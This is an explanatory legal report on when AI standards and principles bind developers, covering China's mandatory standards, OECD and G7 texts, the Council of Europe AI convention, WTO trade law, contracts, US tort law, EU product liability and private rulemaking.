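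GB 44721-2026 replaces a recommended standard from 2024 with "a legally binding safety floor for market access", according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The state could also make the generative AI tests compulsory by reissuing GB/T 45654 as a mandatory standard. Cedar's score of 86 percent would then be a breach of law.

The driving standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. To check this, outside laboratories carry out track, road and simulation tests using three GB/T standards, according to the state broadcaster's report *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (央视新闻, 2026). GB/T standards are only recommended, but a carmaker has to take these three into account because a mandatory standard relies on them.

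China is drafting a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents, which will not be binding until the state adopts it. The national standards administration approved the project on 27 June 2026 and allowed 18 months for it, which points to completion in late December 2027 (国家标准委, 2026). The state-owned operator China Mobile is one of the lead drafters. According to 宜 (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, the standard will cover agents offered to the public and is meant to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access.

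### What the designation tells a developer

In the EU or the United States, a developer has to read the citing law to learn whether a standard is binding. In China, it can learn much of this from the standard's number. Cedar can see from "GB 45438" that it must label its videos as the standard requires, and from "GB/T 45654" that the Standardization Law does not oblige it to run that standard's safety tests.

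Cedar cannot tell from the "GB/T" label whether it can do business without following a standard. It would have to check whether a regulation or a mandatory standard relies on that standard, whether Cedar has publicly declared that it follows it, and above all what the officials handling its filing expect to receive.

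## When do international AI principles and standards create obligations?

International AI principles and standards bind a developer only if a state puts them into its own law or the developer promises to follow them. States can be bound before either happens. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and a government that disregards a voluntary international standard can lose a World Trade Organization (WTO) case brought by another government.

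### The OECD Principles and the Hiroshima code

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2023 and 2024. The text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contains five principles, such as transparency and accountability, for everyone who builds or uses AI, and five recommendations to governments. The wording is general; for example, one clause from 2024 states that mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate" to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

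Only governments and the EU can adhere to the OECD AI Principles. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, counted 47 adherents. These adherents make a political commitment, which the OECD expects them to "do their best" to implement. The OECD can adopt Decisions that bind its members, but it issued the Principles as a non-binding Recommendation. The Recommendation only "calls on" companies to apply the Principles, so a developer does not break the law by ignoring them, nor does a government by failing to legislate.

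An OECD committee reports infrequently to the organisation's Council on the implementation of the AI Principles. In 2024 it reported that adherents were implementing them. Its next report is due within five years of the Principles' latest revision, and later reports are due at least every ten years.

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, which directly addresses organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is also voluntary, and lists 11 actions on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard set of questions about these actions, and 25 did so in the first round, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists Amazon,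 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that had pledged to take part.

CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a civil society group's page, still listed 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026, so participation had apparently not grown in a year. That month OECD (2026) launched a shorter version of the reporting process to attract smaller companies.

The OECD publishes the answers but does not certify the companies, and it warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with" other frameworks. Cedar, a hypothetical model developer, could reuse parts of its report to answer questions from the EU's AI Office, but could not use the report as proof that it complies with the AI Act. The code could still bind Cedar in California if Cedar wrote in its published safety framework that it carries out all 11 actions, because state law requires it to comply with that framework.

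### Three ways into binding law

A legislature can make international principles binding by copying their wording into law. Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system largely in the OECD's terms, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, while the Act includes them in the definition. This definition determines whether a company's software falls under the Act. It is binding because it is part of the Act, so if the OECD revises its definition again, EU law will keep the old wording until the legislature amends it. Copying therefore works like a static reference, except that readers may not notice where the words came from.

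A law or treaty can also cite the text. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade adopts the definitions in the sixth edition of ISO/IEC Guide 2, a 1991 glossary, except for a few terms that it defines itself. A glossary from two private bodies thereby became part of a treaty that now covers 166 WTO members. ISO and IEC have since revised the guide, but the treaty still cites the 1991 edition.

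AI clauses in trade agreements are much weaker so far. Azevedo found five agreements that had them in 2024, including one between the United Kingdom and Singapore. Most of the clauses encourage governments to cooperate on frameworks for trustworthy AI, which gives a developer nothing to comply with.

Finally, judges can use a non-binding text to interpret a binding one. The WTO's *European Communities* ruling (2002), better known as *EC–Sardines*, addressed whether a "standard" under the trade agreement had to be adopted by consensus. The definition in ISO/IEC Guide 2 requires consensus, but the agreement's own definition does not mention it. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, concluded that the negotiators had omitted it deliberately, so a standard adopted by majority vote could count.

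The OECD has published a memorandum explaining its definition of an AI system. The Council of Europe's AI convention borrowed that definition's wording, and its drafters noted the memorandum as a more detailed account of it. A court deciding whether a simple scoring formula "infers" anything could also consult the memorandum, but would not have to follow it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

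The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first international AI treaty intended to be legally binding. It opened for signature in September 2024 but had not taken effect by late 2026. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. A Council of Europe leaflet includes all G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are not listed individually in the database and are presumably included through the EU.

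The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU does not count toward those three because it is not a member state. At least four more signatories must ratify, and the treaty would then take effect after a waiting period of at least three months. If the fifth ratification came in mid-December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

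Even then, the convention would bind states and the EU, not developers. Nearly every duty in the text (Council of Europe, 2024) begins with "Each Party shall". The parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must address the risks but can choose how. It declares either that it will apply the convention's principles to them or that it will take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), these may include voluntary measures, so a party does not have to pass a law.

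The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links how the treaty covers them to the setting in which states negotiated it.

The declarations made so far differ. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply them through the AI Act. The Commission's proposal for ratification, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), provides that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively through" the Act and other EU law. Developers in the EU can therefore expect no new rules from the convention, but it could still influence how judges read existing ones, since EU courts interpret legislation consistently with the EU's treaties where the wording allows.

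Suppose the convention is in force and Alder's hiring tool rejects an applicant, who believes it violated her right to equal treatment. Article 14 requires states to adopt measures that give affected people enough information to contest such decisions. The applicant could not sue Alder under Article 14 and would need a right under her own country's law. If her country had not created one, the country would be at fault, not Alder. Other parties to the convention could raise the failure at their regular conference or try to negotiate, but it sets up no court to hear the dispute.

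In some countries, judges can apply a treaty directly, without a national statute. That would probably not help her much either, because an article that requires governments to "adopt or maintain measures" contains no definite rule that a judge could enforce against a company.

The convention would bear somewhat more directly on Alder if it ranked applicants for a city council, because it might then be acting on behalf of a public authority. The state would have to ensure that this work complied, most likely through legislation or the council's contract.

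### How a voluntary standard defeated a European regulation

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits governments' technical regulations, its term for compulsory rules about a product's characteristics or how it is made. Under Article 2.4, if a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, governments must use it "as a basis for" their technical regulations. They may depart from it if it would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve a legitimate aim.

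Under Article 2.5 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, the WTO presumes that a technical regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows international standards and serves one of the aims named in the agreement. Another government can try to rebut this. The presumption protects a government from challenges by other governments, unlike the presumption of conformity in EU law, which protects a company from a regulator.

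*EC–Sardines* shows how much force Article 2.4 can have. A 1989 European regulation allowed companies to sell preserved fish as "sardines" only if it was *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in European waters. Peru exported a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. A voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body of two United Nations agencies, allowed sellers to call Peru's fish sardines with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". The European regulation did not allow the word even with a qualifier, so Peru brought a case.

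The European Communities, as the EU was known in the WTO, argued that it had used the Codex standard as a basis for its regulation because the standard also reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European species. It proposed that a "rational relationship" between the standard and the regulation should be enough. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that one text is the basis for another only if the two have a very strong and close relationship and do not contradict each other. A government must also take account of every part of the standard that concerns the subject.

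The Europeans also argued that their regulation covered only *Sardina pilchardus*, so the clauses about other fish were irrelevant. The Appellate Body compared this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

The remaining question was whether the exception for unsuitable standards applied. Peru accepted that the regulation's aims of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition were legitimate. The Codex standard would have been unsuitable if European shoppers thought that "sardines" could only mean the European species, but the evidence did not establish this. The panel that first heard the case had required the Europeans to prove that the standard was unsuitable. According to InforMEA's summary, the Appellate Body reversed this, so the complaining government must prove that the standard is effective and appropriate. Peru still won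 because it had produced enough evidence, and the Europeans changed the regulation in 2003.

The Codex standard limited what the European Communities could lawfully prohibit, but it never bound fish canners. Peru's exporters benefited only because their government was willing to sue.

### How far this carries to AI

Suppose a country requires AI stroke detectors to pass its own accuracy test, which conflicts with an ISO test method. If the software comes inside a brain scanner, the product is clearly a good, and a government whose companies make such scanners could bring a case much like Peru's.

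The case is harder if hospitals download the software, and harder still if they send scans to a model on the developer's servers, which looks more like a service. ISO/IEC Guide 2 covers services, but the agreement on technical barriers to trade explicitly covers only products and the ways of making them. The WTO's separate agreement on services has a much weaker provision on international standards. Azevedo reports that members have not agreed how existing WTO rules apply to digital products, though some have notified AI measures to the committee that oversees the technical barriers agreement. These notifications show that governments think the agreement may apply, but they do not settle whether it does. No WTO panel appears to have ruled on an AI regulation.

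A complaining government would also need a "relevant international standard". The OECD Principles probably do not qualify, although the OECD calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected a standard from an international programme that countries could join only by invitation, because membership of a standards body must be open to all WTO members. The OECD also admits members by invitation, but it lets non-members adhere to the Principles, which gives some support to the argument that they qualify. The Hiroshima code, from a group of seven governments, is less likely to qualify. ISO and IEC standards are much better candidates.

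The next obstacle would be the exception for unsuitable standards. If another government complained that the EU should have based its quality management rules on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU could answer that the standard has different aims from the AI Act, as the Commission said when it rejected the standard for this purpose. In *EC–Sardines*, the panel called a standard inappropriate if it is not specially suited to the aim, even if it would be effective. The EU's argument fits that definition well, and the complaining government would have the burden of proof. It would also have to show that a standard about how a company organises its work is relevant to a regulation on products.

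The presumption in Article 2.5 is easier to apply to some AI rules than others. FDA's adoption of ISO 13485 for medical devices would probably qualify, because human health is one of the aims the agreement names. The agreement also names safety, national security and preventing deception, but not equal treatment. A country that based a compulsory bias test on an ISO standard might therefore get no presumption, though it could still defend the test as serving a legitimate aim.

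Timing could matter more for AI than it did in the sardines dispute, where the European Communities argued unsuccessfully that Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement could not apply to a regulation older than the agreement. A government that regulates AI now, before suitable standards exist, may likewise have to reconsider its rules when ISO publishes one.

Enforcement has weakened since 2002. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, and it does not seem to have resumed work. A government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, unless both sides have accepted a substitute procedure. Still, governments often prefer to avoid disputes. A chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and International Economic Law* (2021) argues that the agreement will become more important as countries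 write rules for new technology, partly because it gives them a forum for aligning those rules early.

### Does soft law harden?

Scholars disagree about whether soft law gradually becomes binding or just supplies material for binding law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), accept that states sometimes use soft law as a step towards a treaty, but argue that states often choose it for its own advantages, such as speed and flexibility. Jan Klabbers argues in *The Redundancy of Soft Law* (1996) that a rule can be vague or precise but cannot be partly binding, so courts have to treat it either as law or as something else.

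Within a year of the OECD revising its definition of an AI system in 2023, the wording was in both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. This is only weak evidence that voluntary principles harden into binding law, because the OECD text itself is no more binding than before, and a country that has adopted neither the Act nor the convention can still define AI as it likes. The rest of the Principles have entered law less directly, and the Hiroshima code shows little sign of hardening, given how few companies report on how they apply it.

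Once a government makes a standard part of a regulation, the regulation creates an ordinary legal duty to follow it. Azevedo describes such standards as binding "de facto," but that description fits better where customers or officials expect a company to follow a standard that no law requires.

International principles could in theory become binding without any new enactment, through customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The OECD Principles are a poor candidate for now, because most countries have not adhered to them, and those that have did so under a text that the OECD describes as not legally binding. Even if the principles became customary law, they would mainly bind states.

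For a developer that wants to know its duties today, Klabbers's distinction is more useful, because it leads the developer to look for the statute, regulation or promise that gives a text its force. Hardening better describes what governments can expect over time, but it also gives them more reason to fight over drafts. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack, in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), point out that this happened once WTO law gave Codex standards legal consequences. The same could happen in the ISO and IEC committee on AI if governments come to expect that its standards will be used to decide trade disputes, and those standards might then take longer to agree on and contain less substance.

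## Can a standard bind through a contract or a lawsuit?

A contract can make a standard binding on the companies that sign it, even if no law cites the standard. In a lawsuit over an injury, American courts usually treat a standard as evidence of how a careful company behaves rather than as a binding rule, and following it rarely decides the case. A company can also face penalties for claiming to follow a standard when it does not.

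### How a standard becomes part of a contract

Incorporation by reference works in contracts much as it does in legislation. US courts generally require that the contract clearly identify the other document, that the parties knew about the document or could easily obtain it, and that they agreed to make it part of the contract.

"The supplier shall comply with ISO/IEC 42001:2023" passes the first test, but "The supplier follows recognised AI standards" probably fails because it doesn't identify which documents apply.

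A software company that signs a contract citing ISO/IEC 42001 normally has to follow the standard even if nobody at the company has opened it, because a party can agree to a document without reading it. This is harsher than the rule in *Appalachian Power*, where access to a document did not count as notice. But the software company could have refused to sign, whereas the power plants could not refuse a federal regulation.

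The edition matters in contracts too. In *Shaw v. Regents of the University of California* (1997), a plant scientist had signed an agreement that referred to the university's patent policy, which promised inventors half of the royalties. The university later cut that share. A California appeal court held that the policy in force at the time of signing had become part of the contract, so the university could not change it without the scientist's agreement. A customer that wants its supplier to follow later editions of a standard should therefore say so in the contract.

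A standard cited in a contract can also govern the work of people the parties hire. In *Cities Service Company v. Derby & Company* (1987), which Coglianese describes, two companies traded crude oil and agreed that an independent inspector would measure it using ASTM and petroleum industry methods. The inspector departed from those methods, and the buyer received more oil than it had paid for. The court held that such a departure invalidates the inspector's certificate, even if the contract makes the certificate final. Likewise, a contract might make the result of an outside auditor's bias test final, but a party could still challenge it if the auditor had skipped part of the agreed method.

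### What a customer gets from the clause

Suppose a company called Alder sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain under a contract with this clause: "The supplier shall hold a certificate of conformity to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 throughout the contract." If Alder's certificate lapses, the chain can prove a breach with a single document, without having to show that the tool ranks people badly.

The chain's remedies for the breach are less clear, because damages normally compensate for a loss and a lapsed certificate may not have caused one. The chain would do better to negotiate a right to end the contract or withhold payment. It should also check that the certificate covers the hiring tool, since Alder could have certified only one office or a different product line.

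Even a certificate with the right scope does not guarantee anything about accuracy or bias, so the chain may want to add its own test and limit. In *M. Maropakis Carpentry v. United States* (2008), a construction contract cited an industry standard, set some stricter terms, and required the builder to meet whichever was stricter. The court accepted that a customer may demand more than the industry does.

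A promise to "align with the NIST framework" is harder to enforce because the framework sets no fixed test for alignment. The chain could solve this by listing in the contract the actions Alder must take and the records it must keep. Those terms would bind Alder directly, and the reference to NIST would add little.

Rejected applicants usually cannot enforce any of these clauses, since they did not sign the contract. Courts make exceptions for promises meant to benefit someone else. Motorola had promised a standards body that it would license certain patents on fair terms, and a federal court let Microsoft sue over that promise even though Motorola had not made it to Microsoft directly. But Coglianese notes that both companies belonged to the organisations whose policies were at issue. An applicant who has never heard of Alder is in a much weaker position than Microsoft was.

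### Federal contracts

The US government's purchasing rules also work through contracts. OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets out how agencies should buy AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and covers risk management, interoperability and a preference for American products, according to OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, directs agencies to seek language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Pentagon issued guidance on these aims to its own buyers in October 2026, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Under this guidance, as under OMB's memoranda, a supplier's duties come only from the clauses in its contract.

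The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, spent much of 2026 writing such a clause. In *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, the law firm Wiley traced the clause to M-25-22. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to hand over, on request, "system documentation consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines".

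That duty was narrow because it concerned only documents, and a contractor could have used existing ones, such as the system cards in which developers describe their models. Skipping a test that NIST suggests would not by itself have broken this part of the clause.

Another, broader paragraph of the same draft would have required the contractor to make commercial efforts to ensure that, at the government's request, its system implemented as far as possible any OMB directives on AI issued during the contract. A supplier that signed would have accepted a dynamic reference to future memoranda that otherwise bind only agencies.

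The second draft, in June, used the NIST framework to decide who owed duties. It divided suppliers into four roles, including developer and system integrator, and defined them using categories from an appendix to the framework, according to Holland & Knight (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes Nvidia's objection that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA dropped the role definitions, and in the final clause a subcontractor's duties depend on whether it handles government data.

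GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that it applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and that it overrides conflicting terms of service. The clause cites NIST SP 800-53, a text on security controls, to help define open-source components. GSA rewrote much of the clause between drafts, so suppliers' duties from the first draft may not be in the final version.

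The remedies are stronger than those in many private contracts. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. Will reports that if the government ends the contract because of the contractor's breach, the contractor may owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the maximum would be $500,000.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulations that it can use before formal rulemaking. Officials may try to add the clause to existing contracts, though a contractor would normally have to agree.

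In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), a federal court made an unusual exception to the need for agreement by reading a compulsory clause into a federal contract that had left it out. The exception covers clauses that regulations require and that express an important procurement policy, so it might not cover GSA's clause, which has yet to go through rulemaking.

### Public buyers in the EU

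The EU has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The March 2025 edition, from a Commission-supported network of procurement specialists, has a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. Using the clauses is voluntary. They are attached to an ordinary contract, which must still cover matters such as payment and liability.

The full set turns many of the AI Act's requirements into promises to the customer, which matters more now that the EU has postponed those requirements. If a city buys Alder's tool in early 2027 with the full set attached, it can hold Alder to terms on risk management and data months before the corresponding legal duties start in December 2027. The city would have to enforce the terms itself, since no regulator could fine Alder for breaking the contract.

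Public buyers have less freedom than the supermarket chain to insist on one standard. If a city describes the product it wants by citing a standard, EU procurement law generally requires the city to add "or equivalent". Alder's competitor Birch could then bid by proving that its tool meets the same need in another way.

### Why following a standard does not settle a negligence case

A person who sues for negligence in the United States must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Jurors rarely know what careful engineers do, so a standard can help them judge whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a case about a school playground, a South Carolina court quoted by Fryc called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative". A federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines are admissible but "not conclusive", a rule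 that would suit the NIST framework.

*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by a federal appeals court in New York, gives the classic reason for not treating industry practice as conclusive. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather warnings that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because a receiver was cheap and a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

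The case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts apply its reasoning to negligence generally. A model developer could not escape liability merely by showing that none of its competitors ran a certain safety test, or that no standard called for it. If the test was cheap and likely to prevent serious harm, a jury could find that a careful developer would have run it. This limit matters for AI because a standards committee may take years to add a test that researchers already use.

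Following a standard still helps a defendant. In *McKinnon v. Skil Corp.* (1981), a man injured by a power saw sued its manufacturer. The appeals court let the jury hear that the saw met a voluntary safety standard, and called this compliance "some evidence" of due care. The standard also undermined the man's expert witness, who had noticed the saw's safety mark but knew nothing about the standard behind it.

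Strict liability makes a seller liable for a defective product even if the seller was careful. States disagree about whether juries should hear evidence about standards in these cases. The California Supreme Court allowed such evidence in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018) because it can help a jury weigh a design's benefits against its risks. In 1987, Pennsylvania's highest court excluded a manufacturer's evidence that its electric hoist met an engineering standard, reasoning that being as careful as the rest of the industry does not make a product safe.

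Fryc goes too far in suggesting that following NIST or ISO standards could be "dispositive" in most strict liability cases about AI. In most states a court may consider a standard, but the standard does not decide the case. Meeting a standard also does not always prevent punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. In Fryc's own examples, courts awarded them against manufacturers that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people, or resisted a safer design to save money.

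Fryc also writes that courts are "already" using the NIST framework to define reasonable care, but the decisions cited concern playgrounds, cruise ships, vehicles and other ordinary products. The one AI case cited, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is an example of people suing over a chatbot as a defective product, and Fryc does not describe any ruling in it that relied on an AI standard. It is therefore unclear whether any court had relied on the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 to decide an AI injury case by late 2026. The older cases give good reason to expect that lawyers will try to use these standards in AI cases.

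### When breaking a standard is negligence in itself

In most US states, a defendant that breaks a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the claimant. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The claimant still has to prove that the breach caused the injury, but the jury does not decide how careful the defendant should have been, because the legislature has already decided that.

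A private committee has no authority to make its standard compulsory for the public. If the maker of a stroke detector ignores a voluntary standard, it can argue in court that its own method was just as safe. That argument generally fails if a statute requires compliance with the standard. A mandatory reference in law can therefore affect private lawsuits as well as what a regulator may punish.

States apply the rule with different force. In California, a breach creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, while some states treat the breach of a regulation only as evidence of negligence. Nevada has gone unusually far. In *M & R Investment Co. v. Anzalotti* (1989), its supreme court upheld an instruction that the jury must presume negligence if an elevator violated an industry safety code and the violation caused the injury. Coglianese describes that code as voluntary.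 Other states are unlikely to treat an AI standard the same way.

ISO 13485 is a more realistic example, because FDA has made it part of a binding regulation. A patient whose stroke the software missed could argue that its maker broke federal law by failing to manage risk under clause 7.1. US courts have disagreed about whether FDA's general manufacturing rules are specific enough to support such claims. The patient would also have to show that the gap in the maker's procedures caused the software to miss the stroke, which could be the hardest part.

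California's law on frontier models requires a developer to comply with a text the developer wrote. Suppose Cedar, the invented model developer, promised in its published framework to run a test and skipped it, and its model then helped someone carry out a chemical attack. The victims could argue that Cedar broke a safety statute and that the court should presume negligence. Cedar would answer that the statute never required the test and that only the attorney general may enforce the statute. Even if the court agreed with Cedar, the jury could probably still hear about the broken promise as evidence.

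Complying with a binding rule doesn't guarantee protection from a lawsuit either. Courts usually treat safety legislation as a minimum, so a jury may find that the circumstances called for more. Compliance is a complete defence only where the law makes it one, as some state statutes do, or where federal law displaces the claim.

### The EU's new liability rules

In the EU, people injured by AI products will soon have a stronger claim. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

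An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on other law against Alder.

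Article 10 of the directive requires a court to presume that a product was defective in several situations. One is when the claimant shows that the product violates "mandatory product safety requirements" in EU or national law that were meant to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The manufacturer can then try to prove that the product was not defective.

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses stroke-detection software placed on the market in 2027, and the software misses a stroke because it cannot read scans from an older machine. The patient shows that the software violates a performance requirement in the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. That requirement is meant to prevent this kind of harm, so the court presumes the software is defective. A missing address on the packaging would also violate the regulation, but the court would not presume a defect from it because the address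 has nothing to do with missed strokes.

Departing from a voluntary harmonised standard does not trigger the presumption by itself. The patient might cite *James Elliott* and argue that an officially cited standard is part of EU law. But the directive requires a breach of a mandatory requirement, and the manufacturer was free to meet the law in another way. The patient would have to show that, by leaving out part of the standard, the manufacturer failed to meet the legal requirement behind it. The standard would be useful evidence for this, particularly if the manufacturer could not explain what it did instead.

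A mandatory reference would require no extra step. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could also trigger the presumption, but those for AI in medical devices do not apply until August 2028. Even then, breaching the Act's quality management rules might not be enough, because those rules govern the provider, while Article 10 concerns whether the product complies.

Following a harmonised standard is not a complete defence. The directive protects a manufacturer if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a company that chose a voluntary standard could have chosen a safer design. The directive also provides a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. A standard might help show what experts knew, but it would help little if published research had already described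 the problem.

Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The risk files and test results that a standard requires could therefore end up with the patient's lawyers.

### False claims to follow a standard

A company that ignores a voluntary standard may be acting lawfully until it advertises that it follows the standard. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

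In 2016 the FTC settled a case of this kind against Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists. The company had advertised that the software encrypted patient data to an industry standard and helped dentists meet their privacy duties. The FTC alleged that the software used a weaker method than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST recommends, and that the company knew this. Henry Schein agreed to pay $250,000 and stop making misleading claims about encryption. No court ruled on the allegations, but the case shows that a standard can matter just because a company advertises that its product meets it.

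The False Claims Act penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money, and it can apply when a contractor misreports its compliance with a standard. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had contracts that required it to protect information under NIST's Special Publication 800-171. It reported a security score of 104 out of a possible 110. An outside consultant later calculated the score as minus 142, and the company did not correct its report for almost a year. In March 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims under the Act.

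The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it has lost. A claim to "follow the NIST AI framework" would be harder to disprove because the framework has no score. The FTC would have a much better case if the company had no risk programme at all, or had named a specific test that it never ran.

EU consumer law bans outright a company's false claim to have signed a code of conduct. If Elm, the invented developer that refused to sign the EU's code of practice, told consumers it had signed, it could face action under that law even if its models fully complied with the AI Act.

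## May governments let private bodies write binding rules?

Governments in the United States and the EU may give legal force to a private body's text if a public authority keeps control of what becomes law. An agency can usually adopt a finished standard lawfully after reading it. A legislature takes a bigger legal risk if it accepts a private committee's future standards in advance, or leaves the committee to settle political questions. Those questions are hard to avoid in AI, because a committee writing a standard on bias may have to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

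### Private rules in US federal law

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that let part of the coal industry make rules for the rest. Companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal could agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and everyone in the scheme had to follow those limits. A company that stayed out lost a refund of nine-tenths of a 15 percent tax on its coal, which the Court regarded as compulsion. The Court called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the rule-makers' interests might be opposed to those of the competitors they bound.

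Congress then passed a replacement statute that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices but gave a government commission the power to approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company v. Adkins* (1940).

The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, schools and poorer households. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund will need each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the companies' contributions. The challengers complained that the FCC hardly ever changed the company's figures. The Court voted six to three to uphold the scheme, because the company works under the FCC's rules and the FCC makes the final decision.

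An agency's power to reject privately written rules may not be enough to make such an arrangement lawful, however. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a scheme in which a private authority wrote safety rules for horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute and could not rewrite the rules itself. Congress then gave the agency power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended scheme in 2023.

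FDA's adoption of ISO 13485 for medical devices passes these tests comfortably, because FDA itself decided what to adopt and what to add.

### Why the edition matters

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down a dynamic reference in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). A state law told doctors to rate injured workers under "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. The guide was in its fourth edition when the legislature passed the law in 1996, and in its sixth when a doctor examined Mary Ann Protz, who had hurt her knee working for a school district. Her rating of 10 percent allowed her employer to limit how long she could receive benefits.

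The court objected that the legislature had given the association no guidance on what the ratings should achieve and no limit on how, or how often, it could change them. The legislature responded in 2018 by naming the April 2009 printing of the sixth edition, and the state's courts upheld the new law. Doctors could therefore go back to the same guide the court had stopped them using a year earlier, but this time elected legislators had been able to read it before they voted.

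A static reference is permissible because the private body has, in effect, written a proposal that the legislature then accepted. Under a dynamic reference, the next edition becomes binding without any public official having to accept it.

New Mexico's supreme court was less strict. In 1996 it upheld a reference to the latest edition of the same guide, partly because the association writes it for doctors everywhere and not to influence one state's payments. That reasoning would support a reference to ISO/IEC 42001 fairly well, since companies around the world use the standard for their own purposes. It would give less support to a reference to a standard that a committee wrote mainly to help its members comply with an AI law.

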